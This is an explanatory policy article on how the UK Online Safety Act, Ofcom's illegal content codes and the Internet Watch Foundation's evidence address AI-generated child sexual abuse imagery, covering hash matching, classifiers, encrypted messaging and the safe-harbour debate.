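# The Internet Watch Foundation, the UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's rules on AI-generated child abuse imagery

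## The Act, Ofcom's codes and the IWF's evidence on AI images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and gets companies to take it down. CSAM means images and videos of child sexual abuse that are illegal in the UK, whether made with a camera or an AI system. Since 2023 the IWF has counted AI-generated CSAM and used the counts to press for stricter rules under the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes websites and apps answerable for how they deal with illegal content. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes the illegal content codes, which list measures a service can take to meet its duties. In November 2026 Ofcom announced stronger codes, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* gives the AI-enabled growth of CSAM as the reason.

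### What the Act requires

The Act applies to search engines and to user-to-user services, which are sites or apps where users may encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives social media, forums and dating apps as examples. A service must have links with the UK to be covered, and small firms have no general exemption.

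A provider must first assess the risk that illegal content will appear on its service, then take proportionate measures to reduce that risk. What is proportionate depends on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity, so the same duty requires different measures from a large social network and a hobby forum. The provider also needs systems for removing illegal content. For "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse offences, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* describes a duty to minimise how long the content stays up and to take it down swiftly once the provider knows about it.

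These duties attach to a company's systems and processes. One illegal image on a site does not by itself put the provider in breach. Nor does it matter how the image came to exist: if it is illegal, the duties apply. (Whether the Act reaches the AI tool that made the image is a separate and harder question.)

### The legal force of the codes

The Act leaves the detail to Ofcom. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) laid before Parliament in 2026, explains the legal status of Ofcom's codes. Section 41 of the Act requires Ofcom to publish codes that recommend measures. Under section 49, known as the safe harbour, a provider that takes the measures recommended for a duty counts in law as having met that duty. A provider may instead take other measures if it can show that they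 meet the duty and keeps a record of what it did. Failing to follow a code does not in itself make a provider liable, but under section 50 courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where it is relevant.

The common phrase "hash-matching duty" is shorthand. Hash matching compares the digital fingerprints of files with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Ofcom's codes recommend it to certain services, but the Act itself does not oblige anyone to use it. Government publicity tends to omit this distinction. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the culture department, announced new laws that "force" pornography sites to use the technology, while Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published the same day, said the regulator was "recommending" that they should. The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because a company that declines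 to use hash matching must justify its alternative to Ofcom.

Another effect of the safe harbour is a drawback: a provider that does everything in the code has met the duty, even if it identified a danger in its own risk assessment that the code doesn't cover. Companies can therefore usually leave out any measure that Ofcom hasn't put in the codes. The IWF raised this problem in 2024 and wanted the code to require providers to act on every risk they identify that it doesn't cover.

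Changing a code is slow. Ofcom consults, then sends a draft to the Secretary of State, who can order changes on limited grounds and then lays it before Parliament. Ofcom proposed its latest package in June 2025 and does not expect it to be binding before February 2027.

### The IWF and its interests

The IWF runs a hotline where the public can report suspected CSAM, and its analysts also search for the material themselves. Almost no other private body in Britain may do either, since both involve looking at images that would expose others to prosecution. A memorandum between the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Crown Prosecution Service protects the analysts and recognises the IWF as the body that issues takedown notices in the UK.

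The IWF's *Consultation response form*, its 2024 submission to Ofcom on the first draft codes, describes the rest of its work. The IWF gives companies a hash list, which lets them recognise copies of images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal, and a list of web addresses to block. It also supplies keywords and alerts. The IWF has since taken on a large role in grading police material. It is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the government's Child Abuse Image Database, and by January 2026 it had assessed more than two million images from the database.

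The IWF's money comes almost entirely from the internet industry. According to its 2024 submission, about 60% came from some 200 members, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, with the smallest paying £1,040 a year. Three of its eleven trustees represent industry. The 2024 submission still asked for more than Ofcom had proposed and complained of a "lack of ambition", which is some evidence that the charity does not go easy on its funders. There is more reason to worry that it would ask for too much, because it sells access to a hash list and a code that recommends hash matching creates customers for such lists. The IWF answered that many of the new customers would be small file-hosting firms, which would bring a lot of legal checking and little revenue. That is plausible, but the IWF has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

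### Why AI-made images were already illegal

Existing British law makes AI-generated child abuse images criminal. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making, distributing and showing indecent photographs of children. Since 1994 it has also covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. Because the test is what the image looks like, a prosecutor does not have to prove that a camera was involved or that the child exists.

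The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess certain sexual images of children that nobody would take for a photograph, such as drawings and cartoons. Its definition is narrower than the one for photographs. The IWF's remit also separates the two, covering photographic material hosted anywhere in the world but non-photographic material only when it is hosted in the UK.

Most of the AI material analysts now find counts as photographic. The Japan Times reported that most AI videos from the first half of 2025 were realistic enough for UK law to treat them like real footage. The duties on platforms therefore covered AI-made CSAM from the day they took effect. The argument since then has been about who must look for it and with what tools.

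### What the IWF counted

The IWF has monitored AI imagery since early 2023, but it has not always counted the same thing. The IWF (2026) annual report now presents reports, web addresses, images and videos as separate datasets, and the older figures also need to be separated by what they count.

The IWF's first count came from one dark web forum, where it collected 20,254 AI-generated images over a month in September and October 2023. Analysts assessed 11,108 of them and found 2,978 (27%) illegal under one or other of the two statutes. They did not assess the other 9,146, so the count does not cover the whole forum and cannot be used to estimate a rate for the internet.

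The headline figure for 2024 counts reports, each of which is typically a webpage and may contain many images. The IWF confirmed 245 reports with AI-made CSAM that year, up 380% from 51 in 2023. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 291,730 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2024, so fewer than one in a thousand still involved AI-made CSAM.

IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, an increase of 26,362%. The 2025 total was later revised to 3,443, which gives the other percentage in circulation, 26,385%. Both percentages are consistent with a base of 13. The raw numbers are alarming on their own, but a percentage calculated from such a small base is close to meaningless. If analysts had found 30 videos in 2024, the same 2025 total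 would have been a rise of about 11,400%.

According to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026), analysts placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in category A, the most severe grade in UK law, compared with 43% of videos not made by AI. Some of that gap may come from where analysts found each set. The category A share of AI videos was higher at the end of June, at 78% of 1,286 videos.

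IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up only 14%. That implies roughly 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. If the 8,029 includes the 3,443 videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, to around 4,600, while the number of videos multiplied. Offenders may have moved to video, or analysts may have spent their time elsewhere, but the totals don't show which.

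The IWF found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Children's reports of suspected fakes also rose. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* adds that by the end of June, 268 reports confirmed as CSAM involved suspected fakes. But CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* warns that suspected fakes include other kinds of image editing, so these figures are not a count of AI images.

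The IWF's counts don't measure prevalence. They depend on what the public reports and where the IWF searches, and they have no denominator. A few webpages can change a count substantially; the 1,286 videos from early 2025 were on just 210. Analysts mostly can't see private and encrypted messages. They used to recognise AI images by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that this no longer worked by 2025, which would tend to lower the count.

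The IWF's counts show that the material exists, that much of it is as illegal as a real photograph, and that realistic video went from a rarity to thousands of files in a year. That is nearly all a company needs to assess its risks. But when Ofcom decides whether a measure is proportionate, it has to weigh the costs against the harm the measure would prevent, and a count without a denominator is weak evidence of how much harm that is.

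### How the evidence reached Ofcom

The IWF's standing with Ofcom predates its figures on AI images. In May 2023, during the Online Safety Bill's committee stage in the House of Lords, the minister, Lord Parkinson, named the IWF among the expert organisations that could have a role in the new regime. Baroness Kidron wanted that role made formal. The IWF also gave Ofcom evidence for the first draft codes, and Ofcom used the IWF's data in its volume on the causes and effects of online harm.

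In October 2023, just before the government's AI Safety Summit, the IWF published its forum findings. Its recommendations, such as outside checks on training data, were aimed largely at companies that build AI models. Ofcom covered the subject only briefly in its draft codes. It listed generative AI among technologies it might later add to its risk assessment, and said it had only partly considered the risks.

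The IWF's 2024 submission objected that generative AI was "not a future risk" and cited the forum count as proof. It also criticised Ofcom's standard of proof, arguing that a regulator that waits for strong evidence before recommending anything will always be late with a new technology, and called for a more precautionary approach. This argument has some merit, but the safe harbour gives Ofcom a reason for caution, because once a measure is in the codes, companies must justify any alternative by comparison with it. The dispute was sharpest over classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM and which the IWF wanted in the codes at once.

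When the IWF wrote its submission, it had been in talks with Ofcom on a memorandum of understanding for more than 18 months. They signed it in November 2025, over three years after the talks began, and the IWF (2026) and Ofcom (2026) announced it together on 29 January 2026. Under the memorandum, the IWF's data will support Ofcom's policy work and the two will cooperate on compliance. They had already worked together to identify the services at highest risk of hosting CSAM.

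The text of the agreement is not public. Someone requested it the day after the announcement, but Ofcom refused on 17 March, saying that publication could help offenders get around safeguards (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). That may be right for operational details, but outsiders therefore cannot check what formal weight, if any, the agreement gives the IWF's evidence when Ofcom writes its codes.

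### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** The IWF publishes its first AI findings. The Online Safety Act becomes law on the 26th.
- **Early 2024:** The IWF responds to Ofcom's draft codes.
- **February 2025:** The government announces offences covering AI models designed to make CSAM, and manuals on misusing AI for that purpose. IWF's *Highlights of the year* links the announcement to its own campaign.
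- **March 2025:** The illegal content duties and the first codes take effect.
- **June 2025:** Ofcom proposes additions to the codes, including tools to detect previously unseen material.
- **November 2025:** Ofcom and the IWF sign their agreement.
- **April 2026:** A duty to report detected CSAM to the National Crime Agency starts on the 7th, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026).
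- **May 2026:** Ofcom fast-tracks a hash-matching measure for intimate images shared without consent. The IWF and other child protection groups urge the government to strengthen the Act.
- **16 November 2026:** Ofcom publishes its decisions on the June 2025 proposals, and the amended codes go to Parliament.
- **December 2026:** The amended codes await the end of the parliamentary process. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, gives February 2027 as the date they would take effect if Parliament approves.

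## Hash matching: finding copies of known images

Hash matching is the main tool in Ofcom's codes for finding CSAM. It works the same way for AI-made images and photographs because the software compares only digital fingerprints, called hashes.

### From a confirmed image to a match

An analyst at the IWF or a similar body looks at an image and decides whether it is illegal. If it is, the analyst runs the file through an algorithm that turns it into a short string of digits, called a hash, and adds the hash to a list. The IWF uses Microsoft's PhotoDNA for this. Companies that take the list receive only the hashes, not the images. When a user uploads a picture, the company's software computes its hash and looks for a match on the list. If it finds one, the company can block the upload, take the picture down or send it to a moderator.

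A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Ofcom recommends perceptual hashing for detecting CSAM because it also catches slightly altered copies.

According to Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* (2025), a guide for companies that run such sites, a provider should get its list of hashes from at least one organisation with expertise in identifying CSAM. The list should reflect the full range of material that is illegal in the UK. A list compiled under another country's law could leave out some AI images. A provider may add hashes of images it has removed itself, if it checks them properly first and deletes any listed by mistake. It should also update the list regularly, keep it secure, record how many matches turn out to be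 wrong and let users appeal.

In the government's press release on the November 2026 codes, DCMS said the technology removes content "without anyone having to see it first". In its guide, however, Ofcom expects staff to review matches because matching software makes mistakes.

### An invented example

Suppose a hash is a row of 64 ones and zeros. An analyst confirms that an AI-made image is illegal and adds its hash to a list. A website then hashes each upload, counts the positions at which that hash differs from each one on the list, and treats 8 or fewer differences as a match.

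Someone re-saves the listed image with stronger compression and uploads the new file. The picture looks the same, but its hash differs from the listed hash in 3 positions. Since 3 is below the threshold, the website blocks the upload, which cryptographic matching would have missed.

Someone else then uses an AI tool to generate a new image, which is just as illegal. Its hash differs from the listed one in 30 positions, so the website finds no match and publishes it. A difference of about 30 is typical of unrelated images, such as the listed image and a holiday photograph. Two unrelated hashes agree at each position roughly half the time, so they differ in 32 places on average, with a standard deviation of 4.

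Raising the threshold to 30 would not help, because about 35% of all unrelated pictures would then match any given hash on the list. Even a threshold of 8 has a cost. The chance that two unrelated hashes differ in 8 places or fewer is about one in 3.6 billion, but the website compares every upload with the whole list. If the list holds a million hashes, roughly one innocent upload in 3,600 will match something by accident. A threshold of 4 cuts that to about one in 27 million, but it misses more of the altered copies. The provider has to balance precision, the share of matches that are correct, against recall, the share of copies that the system finds. (These figures assume that the bits behave like coin tosses, which is only roughly true of real images. Deployed systems also use longer hashes, which make accidental matches much rarer.)

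Once an analyst has added an AI image to the hash list, hash matching can stop it from recirculating on every service that uses the list. It cannot catch the image when it first appears. The same limit applies to new photographs, but an AI tool can produce new images far faster than analysts can confirm and list them. Finding unlisted images requires other methods, such as classifiers.

### Who should use it

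Ofcom's codes recommend hash matching in measure ICU C9, which applies to services where users can share images or videos. The measure has changed since the first draft.

| Version | Who should match hashes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of November 2023 | High-risk file-storage and file-sharing services with more than 70,000 monthly UK users; other high-risk services with more than 700,000; large services (more than 7 million) at medium or high risk | Replaced by the final code |
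| Code in force since March 2025 | High-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size; other services as in the draft | In force |
| Extension decided on 16 November 2026 | A wider range of services, expressly including pornography sites where users share content | Before Parliament |

"Risk" here means the risk of image-based CSAM, which the provider assesses. Ofcom normally expects a high-risk rating for file-sharing services that accept images or videos, and for any service with evidence of a significant CSAM problem. A provider that gives such a service a lower rating must record strong reasons.

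The biggest change from the draft to the final code was the removal of the 70,000-user threshold. In its 2024 submission, the IWF backed the lower thresholds Ofcom had proposed for risky services, and said that most of the CSAM it removed was on image hosts and cyberlockers (sites for storing and sharing files). It also wanted the rules overall to focus on small, high-risk platforms, and doubted that Ofcom's definition of "large" would capture some of the services most popular with children. The final code addressed the concern about small, high-risk platforms for file-sharing sites, but a high-risk discussion forum with 500,000 UK users still fell outside ICU C9.

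The November 2026 extension may narrow that gap, but Ofcom announced it without giving user thresholds. Online safety minister Murray (2026) set out the remaining steps in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) contains a similar measure, from May 2026, for intimate images shared without consent. The measure covers high-risk pornography services of any size and otherwise uses much the same size and risk tests as ICU C9. Ofcom wants providers to use a hash list at least as good as StopNCII.org's, the leading database of such images.

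The IWF has supported ICU C9 from the start. When the final code appeared, Ray-Hill (2024), in *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, welcomed scanning for known images and called for more ambition in other areas. In November 2026, the IWF's head of policy called hash matching "tried and trusted" and particularly praised its extension to pornography sites.

The evidence for hash matching shows that automated tools find a great deal of abuse material, but not how much they miss. The IWF cited the large number of reports that companies send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It also quoted Snap's statement that the company had proactively detected 98% of the child exploitation violations it dealt with in the first half of 2023. Neither measure includes images that nobody detected. The IWF itself warned that previously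 unseen material is much harder to catch.

### The IWF as supplier

Companies need a hash list to follow a recommendation to match hashes, and in 2023 Ofcom worried about whether the suppliers of these lists had enough capacity. The IWF said it was ready to supply more companies but described several obstacles.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK privacy law, treats hashes as pseudonymised personal data because there is an extremely small chance that somebody could identify a person from a hash. The IWF must therefore handle its list under data protection law, as it would names and addresses, and can't publish it for any website to download.

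The IWF also vets each recipient and signs a contract with them that controls how they use the data. Removing the 70,000-user threshold added to this work because it brought in more small file hosts, which earn the IWF little. The IWF asked Ofcom and the industry to help it expand and said it would otherwise be hard for the rules to have their full effect.

It also wanted Ofcom to point companies towards suppliers of hash lists, perhaps through some form of accreditation. Ofcom has partly done this. Its guide mentions, as a source of lists, the national bodies that take reports of CSAM. It also notes that there are other suppliers, but doesn't recommend any of them. A company can also pay a third party to run the whole process, so a small firm doesn't have to build its own system.

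### Enforcement against file-sharing sites

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on file-sharing and file-storage services on 17 March 2025, the day the illegal content duties took effect. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025), the regulator wrote to the riskiest providers to say it would formally demand their risk assessments and details of how they dealt with known CSAM. It later opened investigations into seven services.

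Two other services, 1Fichier and Gofile, avoided investigation. Ofcom had serious concerns about both but gave them a short period to fix the problems, and Ofcom (2025) reported that both had deployed perceptual hash matching by October 2025. Ofcom noticed a third service, Pixeldrain, because two services under investigation were redirecting their users to it. Pixeldrain's provider revised its risk assessment to better reflect the danger and installed hash matching. In April 2026 Ofcom said it would take no further action for the time being.

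Of the seven services under investigation, four blocked users in the UK and two went offline, and Ofcom closed all six cases. The seventh service's provider did not comply with two formal requests for information. In February 2026 Ofcom proposed to use a power in the Act to rate that service as high risk, so that the provider could not avoid ICU C9 by failing to complete a risk assessment. The wider investigation was still open in April.

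Of the ten services, three adopted the measure and six became unavailable in the UK. Blocking UK access makes people there less likely to come across the material, as the Act requires, but the images stay online for the rest of the world, and the children in them are hardly better off. The redirections to Pixeldrain also suggest that pressure on one site can send its users to another. The three adoptions are a more solid result, although Ofcom hasn't said how many images the new systems have detected.

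### Private and encrypted messages

ICU C9 covers only content that users communicate publicly, because paragraph 13 of Schedule 4 to the Act forbids Ofcom to recommend, in a code, technology that analyses private communications or their metadata. Companies may still scan private messages voluntarily, subject to data protection law. In 2024 the IWF asked Ofcom to say this clearly, because it feared that companies already doing so would stop.

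The Act lists three factors for deciding whether content is communicated publicly or privately: how many people in the UK can access it, what restrictions there are on access, and how easily users can share it onwards. It sets no number of people above which a group chat becomes public. The IWF asked when large groups on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram would count as public, and it objected to what it saw as an assumption that every encrypted service is private. Ofcom accepted in its final guidance that communication on an encrypted service can be public, and the IWF welcomed this in its response to a later consultation.

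With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company carrying it can't run ordinary hash matching on its servers, even for a group that counts as public.

The IWF's solution is to match images on the sender's phone, a technique called client-side scanning or upload prevention. The app hashes each image before encrypting it, compares the hash with a list, and refuses to send a match. It encrypts and sends other images as usual. The IWF says it is "not technically correct" to claim that this breaks encryption, and points out that companies already analyse content on people's devices. Instagram can blur nude photographs for teenagers, and WhatsApp checks for suspicious links. The IWF also cites Apple's 2021 plan to extend its child protection features, although in 2022 Apple dropped its plan to match users' photographs against a list of known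 CSAM after heavy criticism.

The IWF is right on the narrow technical point that the encryption itself stays intact. Critics reply that people use encrypted apps so that nobody else inspects what they send, and that a check just before encryption defeats this purpose as much as a check afterwards. They also worry that a future government could demand additions to the list, since the same software would work equally well for finding political leaflets. Users can't examine the list because it consists of fingerprints of illegal images. Scanning software on every phone would also give attackers a new target.

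The examples from Instagram and WhatsApp don't resolve these objections, because a blur or a warning leaves the user in control, whereas upload prevention blocks images that match somebody else's list.

At the stricter threshold in the invented example, a messaging service that carried a billion innocent images a day would wrongly flag about 37 of them. At the looser threshold, it would flag nearly 280,000. Longer hashes would reduce both numbers, but someone whose private family photograph is wrongly blocked will want a person to correct the mistake, which may mean showing the photograph to a stranger.

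The IWF's strongest argument is the harm to victims. The charity argues that privacy is a qualified right and that children in abuse images have privacy too, which they lose again every time someone shares the image. This argument is powerful for known photographs but weaker for new AI images, because a hash list cannot detect those whether it is on a phone or a server.

In November 2026, in a comment that DCMS published, the IWF's head of policy welcomed a responsibility on services to act on "available information" about illegal material in encrypted environments. Neither Ofcom's summary of its decisions nor the minister's statement to Parliament lists such a measure. The package does not include client-side scanning.

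### Technology Notices

Ofcom has one power that covers private messages, the Technology Notice. Under section 121 of the Act, it can order a named provider to use accredited technology against CSAM or to make its best efforts to develop or find suitable technology. The bar on private communications applies to the codes, not to these notices.

Before Ofcom can use the power, it must advise the Secretary of State on minimum standards of accuracy, and the Secretary of State must approve and publish them. Ofcom or a body it appoints must then accredit technology that meets the standards before Ofcom can order anyone to use it. Ofcom must also first publish guidance on how it will use the power.

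Before issuing each notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the provider and hear its response, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. If Ofcom wants to impose a particular technology, it must also weigh the effects on free expression and privacy.

Ofcom (2026) said in its February annual report on the notices that this part of the regime was "not active". It planned to publish its advice on accuracy standards by April 2026, but could not start considering an accreditation scheme until the Secretary of State had approved the standards. Even on that timetable, the first order to use a particular technology was a long way off.

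Ofcom's consultation on the notices drew more than 800 responses, and 782 of them came through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, to support end-to-end encryption. This shows organised opposition, but the number of campaign responses is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

The IWF wants Ofcom to use the power as early as it can. It fears that if Ofcom keeps stressing how high the threshold for using it is, companies will stop taking the threat seriously. It also asked Ofcom to give little weight to the customers a messaging company might lose by scanning, and to avoid accuracy standards so strict that no product could meet them.

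Its best argument concerns the requirement that a measure be "technically feasible". If only measures the industry has already tried count as feasible, a company can rule out a measure by declining to try it. The option of ordering a company to develop technology partly addresses this problem, but anything the company produces must still aim to meet the accuracy standards.

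## Detecting images that are on no list

Hash matching misses a new AI-generated image until an analyst has added its hash to a list. To find it sooner, a company needs a classifier, a machine-learning system that estimates from an image's content whether it is CSAM.

Developers train a classifier on images that people have already labelled as illegal or harmless. The classifier learns which visual features tend to go with each label and gives every new image a score. The company chooses a cut-off and either sends images that score above it to a moderator or blocks their upload. The cut-off involves the same trade-off between missed images and false alarms as the threshold in hash matching.

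A hash match means that a picture closely resembles one an analyst has already judged, whereas a classifier's score is an estimate about a picture nobody has judged. Some of these estimates are hard to get right, because a 17-year-old can look much like a 19-year-old and a family's bath-time photograph shares some features with an abusive one. The person in an AI image may have no real age, so the classifier has to estimate whether they look like a child. British law also goes by appearance, so the classifier doesn't need to work out whether a camera or an AI tool made the picture.

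The two methods work best together. A classifier can find new images for analysts to list, and hash matching then spares them from viewing copies. In its 2024 submission, the IWF described how Google's matching tool does this for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so staff there can prioritise images they have never seen.

### Why the first codes left classifiers out

Ofcom's draft codes of November 2023 recommended hash matching but not classifiers. It said it did "not yet have the evidence base" to make proposals on machine learning for unknown content, and would return to the subject in later versions of the codes.

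The IWF called this a "major oversight", mainly because large companies already used classifiers. Facebook, now Meta, announced in October 2018 that it was using machine learning to detect previously unknown child exploitation images as users uploaded them. Google lent its classifier to other organisations, which had run more than six billion images through it. The IWF thought lack of evidence was an unacceptable reason to postpone something that was already established practice.

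These examples show that classifiers were feasible, at least for companies with the resources of Meta and Google, but not how accurate they were. The figure of six billion images measures use, not how many flags were right. The IWF did cite an error rate from a Microsoft paper of October 2023, but that system examined file paths (the names of files and folders) rather than pictures, and an image classifier could do better or worse. The researchers trained the system on more than a million paths from criminal investigations and reported accuracy of up to 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% on ordinary paths from the web.

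Ofcom also had a legal reason to be careful. Classifiers are a form of "proactive technology", the Act's term for tools that analyse content or behaviour without waiting for a report. Before recommending such a tool, Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias it is. The companies held the best evidence on this, but Ofcom had no power to demand it until 10 January 2024, about two months after publishing the draft. Ofcom's answer in 2023 was therefore reasonable, but it became less so the longer Ofcom had that power.

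The IWF replied that no technology is 100% accurate and that Ofcom should set realistic expectations. It also quoted an April 2023 letter in which Ofcom's chief executive told peers that the regulator could "move very quickly" on illegal content. The final codes of December 2024 still did not recommend classifiers.

### From proposal to decision

Ofcom changed its position in June 2025. According to WiredGov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*, Ofcom proposed that some services should assess whether automated tools could identify content including previously undetected CSAM, fraud and material promoting suicide, and should use those tools where they were available and had proved effective.

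This measure was looser than hash matching, because each provider would judge the available tools against "proactive technology criteria". In a note on the consultation, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2025) describes a related measure for content harmful to children, under which providers would also check the tools they already had and correct any that fell short. It lists file-storage and file-sharing services among those the proposals would affect.

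The consultation closed on 20 October 2025. Ofcom's *Online safety bulletin December 2025* (2025) kept the main condition: high-risk services should adopt tools to detect new CSAM "where these are accurate and effective". The condition is sensible, but it gives companies that don't want to pay for a classifier a reason to conclude that none is good enough.

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that "certain service providers" use proactive technology that can detect CSAM images nobody has identified before. Martin describes these providers as large technology platforms and reports that the measure covers only content that users share publicly. Ofcom's announcement gives no user thresholds, so it doesn't show which smaller file-sharing sites the measure covers. If Parliament approves the codes, the measure will take effect in February 2027.

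Under the final version, high costs or the need to redesign a service will not be enough on their own to justify leaving the technology out. A provider is exempt if the measure would "materially compromise the security" of its service. For encrypted chats, the revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by signs such as its profile picture or description. Ofcom accepts that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

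In 2026 Ofcom dropped its plan for automatic fraud detection because, as Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. It had held classifiers back in 2023 for much the same reason. In spring 2027 it will consult on tools that detect a broader range of harms.

The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said in the DCMS press release that the charity was pleased services would now have to take steps against "unknown" material. She also said the IWF's evidence had helped shape the codes, and IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* says the same. Ofcom's announcement cites no IWF figures. The IWF's counts are good evidence that new illegal images keep appearing, but they don't provide the evidence about the tools that Ofcom said it lacked in 2023.

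### False alarms at scale

Privacy campaigners worry that classifiers will flag innocent people. How often this happens depends on both the classifier's error rate and how rare illegal images are among the uploads it checks.

Suppose a social network's users upload 100 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal images finds 900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags only 0.1% of the nearly 100 million legal images, it produces about 100,000 false flags, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

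With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the same network gets 900 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so almost half the flags are correct. Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms but also miss more of the illegal images. To reach 0.001% and still catch 90% of those images, the company needs a better classifier.

The same classifier's flags are much more likely to be correct where illegal images are common. If users of a badly abused file-sharing site upload a million images and 10,000 of them are illegal, nine in ten flags will be correct even at the worse false-alarm rate.

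| Invented service | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network: 100 million uploads, 1,000 illegal | 0.1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Social network: 100 million uploads, 1,000 illegal | 0.001% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| File-sharing site: 1 million uploads, 10,000 illegal | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The critics' objection is therefore strongest for large, general-purpose networks, which the new measure most clearly covers. It is weak for file-sharing sites with a serious CSAM problem, which is a good reason to include those sites whatever their size.

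Under the November package, platforms must permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they didn't want. Companies must also report CSAM they detect to the National Crime Agency. If every flag from the first network in the table were acted on without checking, more than 99 in 100 accusations would be false, and the police would have to search through about 100,000 useless reports for the 900 that mattered.

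Human review prevents most of this, but it takes time. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per image, checking the flags takes about 840 hours at the higher false-alarm rate and 16 hours at the lower one. Moderators also make mistakes, especially about age. Yet Ofcom's announcement of the decision sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of flagged images that a person must check. The government's accuracy standards, in force since September 2026, apply to tools that Ofcom orders a company to use through a Technology Notice.

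Ofcom replies to the critics that it is confident in the tools for detecting CSAM images and that it limits their use to public content. The limit answers much of the privacy objection, since a moderator who checks a public post sees only what its author chose to publish. But it doesn't help someone who loses an account over an innocent picture. Ofcom's confidence in the tools would be more persuasive if there were published error rates from different kinds of services. Outsiders can't easily measure these, because testing a classifier requires a collection of illegal images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold.

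In a May 2026 response to a government consultation on children's lives online, the IWF (2026) and allied charities proposed detection on all devices. They wanted both known and new images blocked eventually, but asked ministers to start with known images because those can be detected very accurately.

### The argument over safe harbour

The history of classifiers illustrates the main complaint about safe harbour, the rule that a provider following the codes has met the duty they cover. For at least 23 months after the first codes took effect, a platform could identify new AI-made CSAM as a serious danger in its own risk assessment, use no classifier, and still meet its duty by following the codes.

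In the same May 2026 response, the IWF and its allies asked the government to abolish safe harbour, arguing that it discourages companies from going beyond the minimum and holds back innovation. They proposed that every provider should instead have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it had identified. They also wanted the government to relax the requirements that measures in the codes be "clear and detailed" and "technically feasible", so that Ofcom could set more demanding goals based on outcomes.

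Much of this duty already exists. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* explains that section 10 of the Act requires providers to take proportionate measures to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks in their latest assessment. If safe harbour were abolished, following the codes would no longer automatically satisfy that requirement.

Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government drew up its original plans for the law, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that a list of rules for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He was defending the Act's broad duties, which he thought Ofcom could use more forcefully. Another witness, the former minister Damian Collins, said Ofcom had told the committee that platforms have no obligation to scan proactively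 for illegal content. He thought this misread the Act, which requires measures to prevent people from encountering such content.

If Collins described Ofcom's position correctly, that position is consistent with the decision Ofcom announced 13 days later, because a code can recommend scanning even if the Act doesn't require it. But Ofcom's reading makes every omission from the codes more important.

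There is little evidence that safe harbour holds companies back. Meta and Google adopted classifiers years before any code recommended them, and the charities' statement names no company that reduced its efforts to match the codes. The rule probably has little effect on companies that already do more than the minimum. It matters more for those that want to do as little as possible, whose risk assessments may also be poor.

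But safe harbour gives companies legal certainty. Without it, a small provider would have to guess whether a regulator would later consider its precautions reasonable. A nervous provider might buy a poor classifier or delete lawful pictures to be safe. The IWF recognised part of this problem in 2024, when it complained that Ofcom's proposals were too complex for smaller firms and asked for much clearer guidance on what they had to do.

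Proportionality is another reason to keep the rule. Ofcom has to weigh each measure's benefits against its costs and its effects on privacy and free expression. An open-ended duty would leave companies to do more of that weighing themselves, in private. This matters because, as the false-alarm figures show, a classifier that is worth using on one service could be harmful on another.

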